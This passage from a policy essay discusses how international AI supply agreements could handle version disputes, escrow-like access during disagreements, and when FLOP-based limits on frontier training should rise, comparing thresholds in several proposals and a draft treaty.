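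If the parties can't agree on a new version, the old one should continue for one more year. After that, only the calendar delay should apply until they agree. This fallback has to be tolerable for both parties, or one of them will block the new version to get it. A supplier might do so in a period of fast progress, so the recipient could ask for a shorter calendar delay, such as nine months, if the supplier rejects a version the laboratory has recommended.

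Supply during a dispute needs the same care. Mondaq reported that when Argentina appealed, the court made it pay €310 million, roughly a fifth of the judgment sum, into escrow. Access at a quarter of the volume works similarly, since each side bears part of the burden of delay. The guarantee that existing service will continue matters even more to the recipient, because otherwise the supplier could cut off all access over any disagreement.

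### Raising agreed compute limits

The recipient's commitments also need revision rules. A promise to give up frontier development has to specify which training is forbidden, and many proposals set that limit in FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Only four specify thresholds, and the limits above which they prohibit training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

A fixed compute limit goes out of date in two ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that rate, frontier compute grows by a factor of about 1,000 in five years (2¹⁰), and the recipient could argue that its limit has become too strict. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result. If they halve it every eight months, which is an uncertain estimate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years after signing achieves what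 would have taken about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at signing (2⁷·⁵ ≈ 181), and the supplier could argue that the limit has become too loose.

The strictest of the four is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of runs above 10²², partly to track algorithmic progress. According to its notes, a limit on capabilities would be preferable, but compute is an available proxy.

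Finke examines when such a limit should rise and finds that none of the comparable treaties on arms, climate and the ozone layer specifies conditions that would end it entirely. Finke rates possible conditions on criteria including how accurately they reflect a fall in risk and how easily the parties could verify them.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High |
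| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High |
| Enough progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium |

Because the most accurate condition is hard to define today, Finke recommends defining it later. The limit would hold for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A similar body could choose an index's successor, but access should not depend on whether that body succeeds, so calendar time has to remain the default measure.

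A recipient may want its compute limit to rise automatically if the supplier misses the outer date. A missed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to whether training has become safer. Extra service, or a shorter delay for the next models, would be a better first remedy, with withdrawal as the last resort.

Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. He intends the figure for states that need to respond to an outside rival. A recipient without models of its own could not replace a hosted service in four months. The supplier should therefore have to give much longer notice, such as eighteen months, and keep delivering new models until the notice period ends.
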